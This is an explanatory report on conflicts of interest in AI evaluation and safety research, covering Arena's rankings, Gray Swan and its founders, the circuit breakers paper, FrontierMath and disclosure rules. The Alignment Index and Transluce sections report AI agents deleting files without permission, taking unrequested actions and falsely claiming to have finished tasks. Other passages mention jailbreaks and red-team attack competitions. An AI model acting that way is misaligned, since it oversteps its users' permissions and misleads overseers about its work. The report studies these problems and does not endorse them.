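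Arena's data may be quite valuable. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different mixtures of data. On a test called ArenaHard, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model, and the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard.

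In October 2026, however, Arena published evidence that such data can help on one of its live leaderboards. Its researchers trained image models on 5 million of its users' votes, together with explicit scoring criteria. One of the models reached second place on Arena's ranking of image generators, which means Arena has ranked a model its own researchers trained. The images may really have improved, since people preferred them. But a developer with more of Arena's data could therefore climb the ranking without anyone at Arena altering a score.

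### Critics with a stake of their own

Eight of the 13 people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked at Cohere or its research lab, and Arena ranks Cohere's models. The paper discloses this at length and explains that the study began after the Cohere team noticed that Arena was showing one of their models less often than proprietary ones. Arena's reply was no more neutral, because the new company's business depended on its reputation.

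The most reliable findings are those that both sides accept or outsiders can check. Both sides agree that developers tested multiple unreleased variants and that Arena published scores only for models that became public. They disagree about how much this distorted the ranking and whether smaller developers had a fair chance to do the same. The evidence for a large distortion is weak, but there is good evidence that readers lacked information they needed about how many variants developers had tested for each published score.

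### The Alignment Index

Until 2026, Arena was only indirectly relevant to alignment research, because its users voted for the answers they liked. On October 8, 2026, it announced its new funding and published the Arena Alignment Index. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which AI agents worked on real users' tasks. These agents can do things like run programs, edit files and search the web.

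According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index covers three kinds of failure:

- The agent does something that the user didn't ask for.
- It attributes a statement or fact to the wrong source.
- It falsely claims to have finished a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion.

Arena names OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models, and reports that alignment is improving from one generation to the next. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or falsely claimed to have made checks. IT之家 describes a preliminary ranking with several OpenAI models near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

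Real tasks are a major strength of the index. A model may behave better if it recognises a test, and a user's request to fix a broken program looks less like one. But Arena has more discretion here than in its original ranking, where thousands of users decide the winners of battles without knowing which models they are judging. In an alignment index, somebody has to define misconduct, choose the sessions and decide how serious each failure is.

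*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of them. Misrepresented success can be hard to define. In one session, the agent said it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. A strict grader would call this a false claim of completion, while a lenient one might excuse it because the agent had converted the others.

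The weight given to each failure can also decide which model comes first. These figures are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unrequested action | 1% | 3% |
| Sessions with a wrong attribution | 2% | 3% |
| Sessions with a false claim of completion | 6% | 2% |
| Average with equal weights | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Average if unrequested actions count double | 2.5% | 2.8% |

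Model B is better with equal weights, and model A is better if unrequested actions count double. Both weightings are defensible. If one of the two companies were a large customer, people at Arena could come to find that company's preferred weighting more reasonable without noticing why, much as Murrie's forensic experts leaned towards the side that had hired them.

Reading 90,000 sessions at five minutes each would take a person 7,500 hours, so an index of this size is hardly practical without AI judges. A week before it published the index, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do. That result is about choosing between answers rather than detecting misconduct, but it is a reason to be careful when a judge comes from a company whose models are in the ranking. Human reviewers can catch some of these errors, as long as they don't know which model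 they are reviewing.

Arena can also choose which sessions to include in the index. According to Arena, users ran 128,244 sessions in its agent mode in one recent week, more than the whole index covers, and 17.5% of the tasks were code writing. A developer whose model is more reliable with code than with sources would benefit if the index included more programming.

### A safety ranking without the closed models

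Arena released a second ranking of this kind on December 3, 2026. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, including requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Each model received each request five times in an environment with no internet connection, and AI judges decided whether the model had helped.

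The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2% for MiniMax's M3.1 Flash. Arena also reported a stricter measure, under which a model fails if it complies at least once in five attempts. By that measure, the average rises to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's rate to 68.3%.

All 15 models in this first edition have openly available weights, so the ranking currently contains embarrassing figures about open models and none about closed ones. Arena has said it will test closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, with the same method. There are innocent reasons to start with open models, since a tester can run them in isolation without the developer's cooperation. Some of their developers may also be Arena's customers. Testing open models first would look worse if the closed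 models' results never appeared, or if their developers could see the results before publication and ask for changes to the method.

### What the safeguards cover

LMArena promised in its first funding announcement to keep the platform open and neutral and to test every model fairly. In December 2025 it released the code that turns votes into rankings, and in April 2026 it released the full history of its leaderboards, according to Arena. It also reports confidence intervals, shows when models are statistically tied, and funds independent research on AI evaluation.

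The code and the history make it harder to alter a published score unnoticed, but they are much less useful for checking decisions made before the calculation. Outsiders can rerun the formula on the votes Arena releases, but Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the released data left out private battles. Outsiders also cannot tell from open ranking code whether the definitions in an alignment index changed after somebody saw the first results. The research funding may produce useful criticism, but it gives the researchers an industry tie to Arena, and they may hope for another grant.

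Arena could address the remaining problem most directly by disclosing beside each model whether its developer is a paying customer and how many variants the developer tested before release. It could also publicly commit to the Alignment Index's definitions and weights before scoring the next set of models.

### Does payment affect rank?

No published evidence appears to show that paying Arena improves a model's rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not test this, and it could not have tested the paid evaluation service, which launched five months after the paper appeared. Meta tested its 27 variants before the company existed, so evaluation fees can't explain why Arena allowed private testing. Even as an unpaid project, though, Arena had a reason to accommodate large developers, because it needed access to their models.

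The paid service could make the old problem worse. LMArena wrote in January 2026 that its first product had led to huge demand for performance insights and "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data". If customers can pay for battles with unreleased variants, a richer company can try more of them. If customers also receive users' questions and votes, that company can train on more of what Arena measures. Its rank would then rise because of what it bought, even if Arena applied the same rules to everyone.

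Researchers could look for an effect of payment on rankings by comparing each developer's Arena scores with its results on unrelated benchmarks, before and after it became a customer. Arena's past scores are public, but there appears to be no public list of customers with the dates when they started paying. Even with that list, a rise in rank after the first payment might mean that Arena favoured the customer, or that the customer used Arena's analysis to build a model that people like better. If the analysis had improved the model in general, its scores on other benchmarks should rise too. A rise only on Arena would suggest favouritism or a model tuned for Arena's users, and researchers would need the underlying votes, including those from private tests, to tell which.

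## The case of Gray Swan and other AI safety organisations with outside ties

Gray Swan, like Arena, sells services to the companies whose AI models it tests. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, also chairs the committee that can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Cases like this can show that conflicts of interest arise in AI safety work and how people handled them, but not how common they are or whether they changed anyone's results or decisions.

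### Tests and protection from one company

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University by Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, now its chief executive. In 2023 the team behind the company got ChatGPT to produce insults and bomb recipes, according to The Bradford Era's *CMU director Zico Kolter joins OpenAI board focused on safety* (2024).

In May 2026 Gray Swan raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's announcement of the round, reports more than 20 customers and mentions in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Despite its title, the only leading developers it names are Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It doesn't give a valuation, so readers couldn't work out the value of a founder's shares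 even if they knew the founder's percentage stake.

Gray Swan has three main products. Shade automatically attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, and Cygnal blocks dangerous behaviour while the system runs. The third, Arena, is a public competition in which more than 15,000 people try to break AI models. It is unrelated to the ranking company of the same name. Gray Swan has recorded over a million attacks from the competition and uses them to train the models behind Shade and Cygnal.

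In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, Kolter explained that the big AI developers are a market for Gray Swan's tests but not for its protection, because they want to build their own safeguards. The protection is for other businesses, such as a company that doesn't want its customer service chatbot writing code.

This gives Gray Swan a reason to be lenient, since a developer that pays for tests would probably like its model to do well. It also gives the company a reason to be harsh, because a business is more likely to buy Cygnal if it has read that even the best models are easy to attack. Nobody could predict from the business model alone which way Gray Swan's results would lean, if they lean at all.

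### Kolter's positions

Kolter's website lists these positions, among others:

- Professor and head of the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon.
- Member of OpenAI's board and chair of its Safety and Security Committee.
- Co-founder and chief technical adviser of Gray Swan.
- Chief expert at the engineering company Bosch.

In its funding announcement, Gray Swan calls Kolter "Chief Scientist and Co-Founder" instead. The difference could matter to the university, which expects professors to take leave for the most demanding company jobs but allows them to advise a company while they teach. Neither title shows how many hours the work takes.

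Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its safety committee a month later, when chief executive Sam Altman left the committee. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman's removal seemed to be a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. The committee can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) describes how this power became more important in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure. Kolter can observe meetings of OpenAI's for-profit board but sits only on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company.

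That separation addresses the conflict between safety and the interests of OpenAI's investors, but not the conflict created by Kolter's interest in Gray Swan, whose services OpenAI uses. If the committee decided that a new model needed another round of outside testing, Gray Swan could get more work. If it delayed the release because of Gray Swan's findings, OpenAI's managers might prefer a more lenient tester next time. The committee could also have to weigh Gray Swan's results against a competitor's.

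Gray Swan also tests models from Anthropic and Meta, which compete with OpenAI. A person with senior roles at both Gray Swan and OpenAI could learn something at one that would be useful to the other, and would need to avoid sharing it.

There is no public evidence that any of this has affected a decision. The committee's known work suggests some independence from OpenAI's management. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog coalition that opposed the restructuring, Kolter testified in the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a release, and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. He also testified that OpenAI had not pushed back.

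There is also a good argument for appointing someone like Kolter. A committee that judges whether models are safe needs a member who understands how people attack them, and many of the people who know this best work for AI companies or have started one. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that Kolter seemed a good choice. Kolter has also argued that the public can't rely on AI companies to do all their own auditing. That view is good for Gray Swan's business, but evidence from other fields on inventors who test their own methods also supports it.

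### What is public about recusal and shares

Neither OpenAI nor Kolter appears to have said publicly whether Kolter steps aside when the committee discusses Gray Swan's work. The size of any stake he holds in the company doesn't appear to be public either. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment to its board, it described him as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser but did not mention that he had co-founded the company. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* did the same, and mentioned neither shares nor a management plan.

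OpenAI may have conflict-of-interest policies that it hasn't published. Its agreements with the attorneys general require it to maintain such policies, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not disclosed the details. The committee owes its duty only to OpenAI's mission. That duty formally rules out favouring Gray Swan, but it doesn't specify when the chair should be recused.

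OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists eight of its nine directors as independent and reports no business transactions with directors or companies they control. But the return covers only OpenAI's nonprofit, so it wouldn't have to disclose a contract between Gray Swan and OpenAI's for-profit arm. It also counts a company as controlled only if directors and certain other insiders own more than 35% of it.

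Critics have paid more attention to other directors than to Kolter. Not For Private Gain lists six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of three OpenAI customers. Kolter isn't among the six, although Gray Swan names OpenAI as a user of its platform. Selling to OpenAI gives a director much the same kind of conflict as buying from it.

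OpenAI has dealt openly with at least one similar conflict. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board, with a note on his recusal in connection with a position as senior technical adviser. In another case, two OpenAI directors, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had a financial interest in Helion Energy, a fusion company from which OpenAI was considering buying power. Local News Matters (2026) reported from the Musk v. Altman trial that they disclosed this to the board and did not vote on the deal.

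If Kolter had to recuse from every release that Gray Swan had helped to test, the committee might make some of its most important decisions without its chair, whom OpenAI recruited for technical expertise. A narrower rule could keep Kolter out of decisions about which testers to hire and what to pay them, and have another member lead the discussion when Gray Swan's findings are disputed. OpenAI could publish such a rule in a sentence or two without revealing anything about its models.

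### The circuit breakers paper

Gray Swan's founders also publish research on the kind of product the company sells. In June 2024 Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, presented a method that interrupts a language model while it is producing a harmful answer. Instead of filtering text, the method retrains the model so that its internal activity on harmful text no longer resembles what it was before. The training minimises

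L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖g − g′‖

Here h and h′ are the internal states of the original and retrained models on harmful text, and g and g′ are their states on ordinary text. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model away from its old behaviour on harmful text, and the second preserves its behaviour on ordinary text. The weights a and b change during training so that the first term dominates at the start and the two count equally at the end.

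Zou and colleagues tested the method on two open models, with harmful requests in their plain form and under nine kinds of attack.

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, original model | 76.7% | 38.1% |
| Harmful requests answered, model trained against one type of attack | 31.7% | not tested |
| Harmful requests answered, with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Harmless requests refused, original model | 2.0% | 2.2% |
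| Harmless requests refused, with circuit breakers | 3.4% | 6.2% |

These are large improvements, and scores on standard tests of ability barely changed. But the Llama model refused almost three times as many harmless requests as before, although the abstract says the method works "without sacrificing utility". Zou and colleagues also trained a model called Cygnet that combined circuit breakers with other techniques, and wrote that it reduced harmful output by roughly two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. The average in their results fell from 38.1% to 0.8%, a factor of about 48. Readers can find both discrepancies in the paper's reported numbers, and audits of machine learning have found bigger ones in papers with no obvious commercial interest. The conclusion is more careful and limits the claim to harmful content in single-turn conversations.

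Schwinn and Geisler (2024), both outside academics, later judged in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original paper may have overestimated the method's robustness. They thanked its authors for sharing code and helping them.

The paper by Zou and colleagues is fairly open about its link to Gray Swan. Nine of the ten authors list the company as an affiliation, three list Carnegie Mellon, and three list the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The contact address belongs to Gray Swan, and the company presents the paper on its research page. According to footnotes, Zou and Fredrikson did the work while at Gray Swan, and Kolter did it "in advising capacity".

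The main text, however, has no competing-interest statement, and the acknowledgements only thank five people for feedback. Readers can tell that a company was involved, but not that four authors had co-founded it, which authors owned shares in it, or whether it planned to sell the method. The footnote about advising could even lead readers to think Kolter had a smaller stake than founders normally have. A sentence naming the founders and shareholders would have fixed this.

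Because the authors listed Gray Swan, surveys of company affiliations would at least count this paper as having an industry tie.

The Center for AI Safety also praised the paper in *AISN #45*, its review of 2024, calling it "breakthrough research" and reporting that, in a competition with cash prizes, it took 20,000 attempts to break a model trained with circuit breakers. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it may still have reason to promote its research, because it has donors to please and its researchers can be as proud of their work as a company's founders.

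### Hendrycks gives up a stake

Dan Hendrycks, the last author of the circuit breakers paper, directs the Center for AI Safety and co-founded Gray Swan. In 2024 the centre's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safety plans and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. When Gray Swan launched publicly that July, opponents of the bill accused Hendrycks of promoting a law that could create customers for his company.

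Later that month, Hendrycks announced on X that he was giving up his shares and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. He said he worked on AI safety out of principle and wanted to correct the impression that he did it for profit. He also challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up their own investments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

The critics had identified a real conflict of interest, since a company that tests AI systems could plausibly gain from a law requiring audits, but they had not shown that money was Hendrycks's motive. He had been warning about risks from AI before Gray Swan existed, and someone who believes those warnings might both support the bill and start the company. No disclosure could have proved his motive either way, but giving up his shares at least meant he would no longer profit as an owner if the bill passed.

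Hendrycks's challenge to the venture capitalists was reasonable too. Investors in AI developers stood to lose money if the bill raised costs, so they also had a financial interest. But one side's conflict of interest doesn't cancel out the other's, and a legislator would still have had to judge the bill on its merits.

Hendrycks divested the month after the circuit breakers paper appeared, too late to affect it. He still had a connection to the company and a reputation tied to methods he had helped develop. The studies of psychotherapists suggest that attachment to a method biases its inventors even when they have no money in it. If so, divestment alone can't make an inventor an independent tester.

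### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath benchmark

Funding can create a similar problem even when nobody owns shares. In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original mathematics problems. Epoch keeps most of the problems private so that developers can't train their models on them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%. On the same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned.

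OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known OpenAI was the funder. After a public complaint in January 2025, Epoch admitted it should have been more open and said its contract had barred it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

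Access to the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI misused them. But a developer that can see the problems can inflate its score without training on them, by testing several versions of its model and choosing the one that does best. Readers could have taken this into account if they had known about the arrangement in December.

Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they took part in future projects. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The second change is more useful for judging a score. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions its developer has than on the 50 set aside, and the two sets are equally difficult, the score is suspect. With only 50 problems the comparison is rough, because a model that truly solves 25% would score between about 13% and 37% on most samples of that size.

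In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. It noted that OpenAI might have used more computing power in its own test, and that the two tests covered different sets of problems. OpenAI's funding evidently did not stop Epoch from publishing an unwelcome result, but that doesn't rule out influence on other decisions.

### Choosing to be a nonprofit

Some researchers try to avoid founder equity. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, launched LawZero in June 2025 to develop AI systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals of their own. A company might have been able to sell this technology, since one intended use is to block dangerous actions by other AI systems. LawZero is a nonprofit, and said it chose this structure to insulate itself from market and government pressures that could compromise safety.

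LawZero is a nonprofit, so nobody owns shares in it that would rise in value with a good result. Bengio and his colleagues may be disappointed if one of its systems fails a test, but no founder would lose a fortune by publishing the failure.

Nonprofits still need money. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, including Jaan Tallinn, who had led an early investment in Anthropic, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Donors can have their own investments in AI and strong opinions about which research is promising. A nonprofit that relies on a few donors may hesitate to publish a result that undermines the idea they funded. Having several donors with different views would reduce that risk, as would grants that continue regardless of the results.

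Nonprofit status also doesn't guarantee that an organisation will stay free of commercial interests. OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory. The nonprofit still controls the company, but now owns shares in it worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain. The directors who can halt an unsafe model therefore serve a charity whose wealth depends largely on how well OpenAI's models sell.

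## What universities, funders and publishers require

Most rules on financial interests require researchers to disclose them to an official at their university, but not to their readers. The professor who owns 8% of a safety filter company could follow every rule that applies to her and still publish a comparison of filters without telling readers about her shares. Which rules apply depends on who funds the study, where she works and where she publishes.

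### Research paid for by health agencies

The Public Health Service, a group of US agencies that includes the NIH, has one of the strictest rules, published in full in eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules). If the professor wants an NIH grant to test whether her filter stops medical chatbots from giving dangerous advice, she must tell her university about any "significant financial interest" related to her job by the time she applies. For a listed company, shares and the past year's payments count only if together they exceed $5,000. For a private company, shares of any value count, including those of her spouse and dependent children. She must update the disclosure every year and within 30 days of acquiring a new interest.

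A university official then decides whether the research could affect the shares or the company, and whether the shares could directly and significantly affect how she designs, conducts or reports the research. If both are true, the university must put a management plan in place before it spends any of the grant. The plan might require her to disclose the shares in her papers, accept an independent monitor, let somebody else run the tests, or sell the shares. The regulation lists these as examples and leaves the choice to the university, so a plan could require only a one-line disclosure.

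The university also reports the conflict to the funding agency, and the public has a right to some of the information. The university must either post it online or answer a written request within five business days, though few readers will think to ask. It has to give the professor's name and role, the company, the type of interest and an approximate dollar value, but not the percentage she owns. It may state instead that the value "cannot be readily determined", which it can often argue for a startup. Somebody who asks could therefore learn that she has shares but not whether they are worth $4,000 or $4 million.

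If the professor hides her shares and the university finds out, it has 120 days to review whether the research was biased. It must record its methods and findings, and tell the agency if it finds bias. These reviews are unusual because they examine the research as well as the researcher's finances. They might provide some of the direct evidence on bias that is missing elsewhere, but they cover only cases where somebody broke the rules, and the regulation doesn't require universities to publish them.

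### The National Science Foundation

A computer scientist is more likely to have a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), whose policy is looser. NSF's *Chapter IX*, the part of its grant guide that covers conflicts of interest, exempts shares worth no more than $10,000 and amounting to no more than 5% of a company. The professor's 8% stake exceeds both limits, so she must disclose it to her university when she submits the proposal.

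The exemption matters more for people with small stakes in very young companies. Suppose a colleague receives 4% of a new company when it is worth $5,000. The shares are worth $200, so NSF's policy exempts them, while the Public Health Service would require immediate disclosure. If investors later value the company at $50 million and the colleague still has 4%, the shares are worth $2 million. The exemption ended when their value passed $10,000, but NSF lets universities collect updates once a year, so the colleague could finish a paper before the next form is due.

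NSF defines a financial interest in much the same words as the Public Health Service's 1995 rule. The Public Health Service replaced that rule in 2011, in a notice that quotes the earlier definition (Federal Register, 2011), but NSF has not made the same change.

The university decides whether the professor has a conflict and what to do about it. It has to tell NSF only if it can't manage the conflict satisfactorily, or if it lets the research go ahead without conditions. It may set no conditions if they would be ineffective or unfair and the benefits to science, technology transfer or public welfare outweigh the risk. A university that hopes to earn money from the professor's company would itself be judging the benefits to technology transfer. The policy gives the public no right to see the university's decisions or its reports to NSF.

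NSF deferred the new edition of its guide that it had planned for 2026, then proposed a broader replacement. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarises the main changes for a federation of biology societies. They include new rules on disclosing money from abroad but nothing about researchers' shares in their own companies, though the full draft contains more than the summary. The comment period closed on August 24 (Neely, 2026, *FASEB Urges NSF to Revise Draft Financial Assistance Guidance*).

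The Department of Energy, which funds AI research, gives researchers 15 days to report a new financial interest under a final rule that took effect in August 2026, according to the University of Oregon's *Financial Conflict of Interest Agency Regulations*.

### Work without a federal grant

These federal rules depend on federal funding, so they don't apply if a company, a foundation or a donor pays for the study. Philanthropists and AI companies fund a good deal of alignment research. The professor may not even need a grant, because running 500 attacks against three filters costs little compared with a clinical trial. In these cases, any duty to disclose comes from her university or publisher.

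Stanford has the broadest rule of the three universities compared here. Its *Policy on Conflict of Interest and Conflict of Commitment* requires all faculty members to disclose, at least once a year, financial interests that reasonably appear related to their university work, regardless of who funds the research. They also need approval to start a company, or to acquire 5% or more of one that is related to their work or licenses Stanford's technology. The policy's examples of conflicts include research that could reasonably appear to affect the finances of a company in which the researcher has an interest. The professor's comparison of filters fits that description even if she pays for it herself.

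Carnegie Mellon focuses on sponsored research, meaning projects with an outside funder. Its *Compliance with Conflict of Interest in Research Requirements* (2023) requires everyone named in a funding proposal to disclose any shares in a related private company. In one of its examples, a founder whose company uses technology from her university laboratory must disclose her shares, which "may or may not" amount to a conflict. The university considers how large the interest is, whether the research could change its value, and whether she could influence the company's decisions. For unfunded research, or research funded by gifts or the university, the compliance office requests disclosures only case by case.

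Carnegie Mellon's *Guidance for Startups* leaves another gap. The office doesn't require a professor to manage the conflict if her startup isn't involved "in any way" in her university research. The examples of involvement are funding, subcontracts, and supplying materials or equipment, but not testing the company's product. A professor who downloads her company's filter like any other customer and uses gift money to test it could reasonably conclude that she has nothing to manage. The university might disagree if it learned of the study, because under its other guidelines it considers whether research could affect the value of her shares.

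Berkeley belongs to the University of California, whose policy for NSF-funded projects covers personal financial interests that the project could affect. Officials on each campus review the disclosure forms. California also requires principal investigators at its public universities to declare, on a separate form, any financial interest in a private sponsor of their research, including a donor who earmarks a gift for it. That form is a public record, which makes California more open than most states. But it covers only interests in the sponsor, so if a foundation pays for the comparison of filters, the professor doesn't have to list shares in the filter company.

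### Company money, students and management plans

Stanford and Carnegie Mellon differ most over whether a founder's company may pay for research in the founder's laboratory. Stanford normally forbids this if the researcher owns at least 5% of the company, invented technology it licenses, works for it on the side, or sits on its board and the company is small. Exceptions include early-stage federal small-business grants and, rarely, research important enough to outweigh the risk. Both exceptions require a strict management plan. Carnegie Mellon allows such funding if the department and the compliance office approve.

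The universities also have different rules on involving students. A doctoral student who works for her supervisor's company depends on the same person for a degree, a reference and possibly shares, and may hesitate to report that the filter failed. Stanford professors may not involve their current students or postdoctoral researchers in their companies, except in rare cases with written approval from the dean and the department chair. Carnegie Mellon asks professors to make sure students don't feel pressured into such work. Its *Conflict of Interest/Commitment Policy* (1988, last revised in 2012) also requires the department head's approval before a graduate student consults for a spinoff.

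Neither rule clearly stops a student from testing the supervisor's filter as part of ordinary university research, where the pressure could be just as strong. When a professor's company is a partner in a project, Carnegie Mellon at least requires her to tell everyone on the project about her connection to the company. Stanford requires professors to be open with students about their outside work and about their obligations to anyone who could benefit from their research.

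A management plan might have a colleague without shares make the decisions that matter most in the professor's paper: which attacks to use, how to tune both filters and when to stop testing. It could also do little more than remind her to disclose. At Stanford, she can't begin the activity that creates the conflict until she and the dean have signed the plan, and the school reviews it at least once a year. Carnegie Mellon bars her from the research until she accepts the plan, and works with her department to monitor it.

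Readers won't normally know which kind of plan she has. Stanford keeps disclosures and plans confidential unless the law or a funder requires otherwise, and Carnegie Mellon limits access to people who need to know. Some secrecy is reasonable because a disclosure may cover a spouse's investments or unrelated consulting work. But the part of a plan that sets out who will choose the attacks is not so private, and publishing it would help readers judge the paper.

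When a professor publishes a paper from work with her startup, Carnegie Mellon requires her to follow the journal's or conference's disclosure rules. If the publisher has no such rules, readers learn about her shares in the startup only if her management plan requires disclosure or she volunteers it.

### When the university owns shares too

Universities have weaker rules for their own conflicts of interest. Stanford's *Institutional Conflict of Interest in Research Involving Human Subjects* (2005) covers shares the university receives in exchange for a licence and the personal holdings of officials such as deans and department chairs. For a department chair, any stake in a private company counts as significant. But the policy applies only to research on people and some exchanges of sensitive health data. If Stanford owned part of the professor's company and she tested the filter on a set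 of written attacks, the policy would not require anyone to review the university's stake.

Stanford revised the policy in July 2026 to cover health data and to replace fixed restrictions on investments and royalties with case-by-case management. The policy also exempts investments by school and department funds that total less than $150,000 in one company. Although $150,000 is a small sum for Stanford, it would buy 5% of a startup worth $3 million, and that stake would be worth $2.5 million if the company's value reached $50 million without further dilution.

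Despite its title, Carnegie Mellon's *Organizational Conflict of Interest* (2016) has a different purpose, which is to meet the requirements of federal agencies and other sponsors, such as the rules for government contractors. The University of California's policy for NSF projects covers investigators' personal interests, so it doesn't apply to UC Investments' stake in Arena.

### The presumption against conflicted researchers

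In most of these systems, a researcher with a conflict may go ahead unless an official decides to restrict her. Under a rebuttable presumption, she may not do the study unless she shows a compelling reason why she should. In a 2008 joint report, American medical schools and research universities recommended this approach for research on people. Stanford used the report in writing its institutional policy.

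Stanford presumes a conflict of interest if a researcher studying human subjects has any shares in a related private company, a related interest worth at least $10,000, or a leadership role in a company that funds the study. To do the study despite the conflict, she must explain why the research is critical and how she will limit bias and the risk to participants. University officials must approve her request, and the board that protects research participants has the final say on conditions. Without approval, she must reduce her interest below $10,000 or give up the study, and she can't avoid the rule by doing the study elsewhere.

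Stanford's *Conflicts of Interest Overview* accepts that there can be compelling reasons to let a conflicted researcher take part in the research. A surgeon who invented a device may be the only person who can implant it safely in the first patients. The professor could make a similar argument for a training method that depends on her skill, but hardly for a filter that anyone can download and run.

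Most alignment papers fall outside the presumption because they test models and have no human subjects. If the professor recruited 200 volunteers to test whether a filtered chatbot gives them safer medical advice, the presumption would apply. It is less clear whether it applies when a study pays people to write attacks or grade answers. Review boards often don't treat these workers as research subjects, because the study collects their judgements of a model rather than information about them.

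The presumption exists mainly to protect participants, and an attack on a language model can't injure a volunteer. But a misleading result could still harm people who later rely on the filter. Applying the presumption to every alignment paper would go too far, because inventors have to test their methods to develop them, and others can usually repeat the tests. A narrower version could cover only comparisons between a founder's product and its rivals. The founder could still publish her own development tests, but someone without shares would have to run the comparison that customers are most likely to read.

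### Journals, conferences and preprints

General scientific journals ask authors to declare competing interests and publish the answers. *Nature* asks about the past three years, *PNAS* four and *Science* five, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues. The professor still owns her shares, so she would have to declare them at all three. If she had sold them for $4 million four and a half years before submitting a paper, only *Science* would ask about them. She might still feel loyal to the company and to the method that made her rich.

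Most alignment papers appear at machine-learning conferences, where the requirements vary more. In its 2025 paper template, NeurIPS tells authors to declare the funding for the work and their competing interests, meaning related financial activities outside it. That should cover founder equity. But authors add this declaration only to the final paper, because NeurIPS hides their identities from reviewers. If an author owns shares in the winning product, reviewers therefore can't cite that as a reason to ask for a stronger baseline.

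ICLR encourages authors to add an ethics statement where they think it appropriate, and lists conflicts of interest and sponsorship as possible topics. ICML's template suggests that authors thank funders and corporate sponsors in the acknowledgements, but includes no request to disclose shares they own. The ACL does not require a conflict-of-interest statement, as Bosten and Kleinberg noted. Neither does arXiv, the preprint server where many alignment papers first appear. A preprint can attract customers and investors months before a conference publishes the final version with its declaration.

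These conferences do ask authors about another kind of conflict of interest. Authors list their employers, recent collaborators and advisers so that the organisers can avoid choosing reviewers with those ties. If the professor lists her company, its employees won't review her work. This protects the review from favouritism, but it doesn't tell readers or reviewers that she would profit from a good result. A conference's conflict-of-interest policy may cover only the choice of reviewers.

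### Do researchers and universities comply?

The most detailed look at how universities handle disclosure forms is now old. The US health department's inspector general (2009), in *How Grantees Manage Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Funded by the National Institutes of Health*, examined 41 institutions that had reported conflicts to the NIH. The most common conflict was owning shares. Ninety percent of the institutions relied entirely on researchers to decide which of their financial interests related to their research, and nearly half didn't require them to give specific amounts. The institutions also didn't routinely check what researchers had told them.

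An official who knows only that the professor has "equity" can't tell a founder from somebody with a few shares, and would struggle to write a sensible plan. Relying on the professor to decide what is related is also risky, because she may believe that a paper on a new type of attack has nothing to do with her filter company, even if the company can use the paper to frighten customers into buying the filter.

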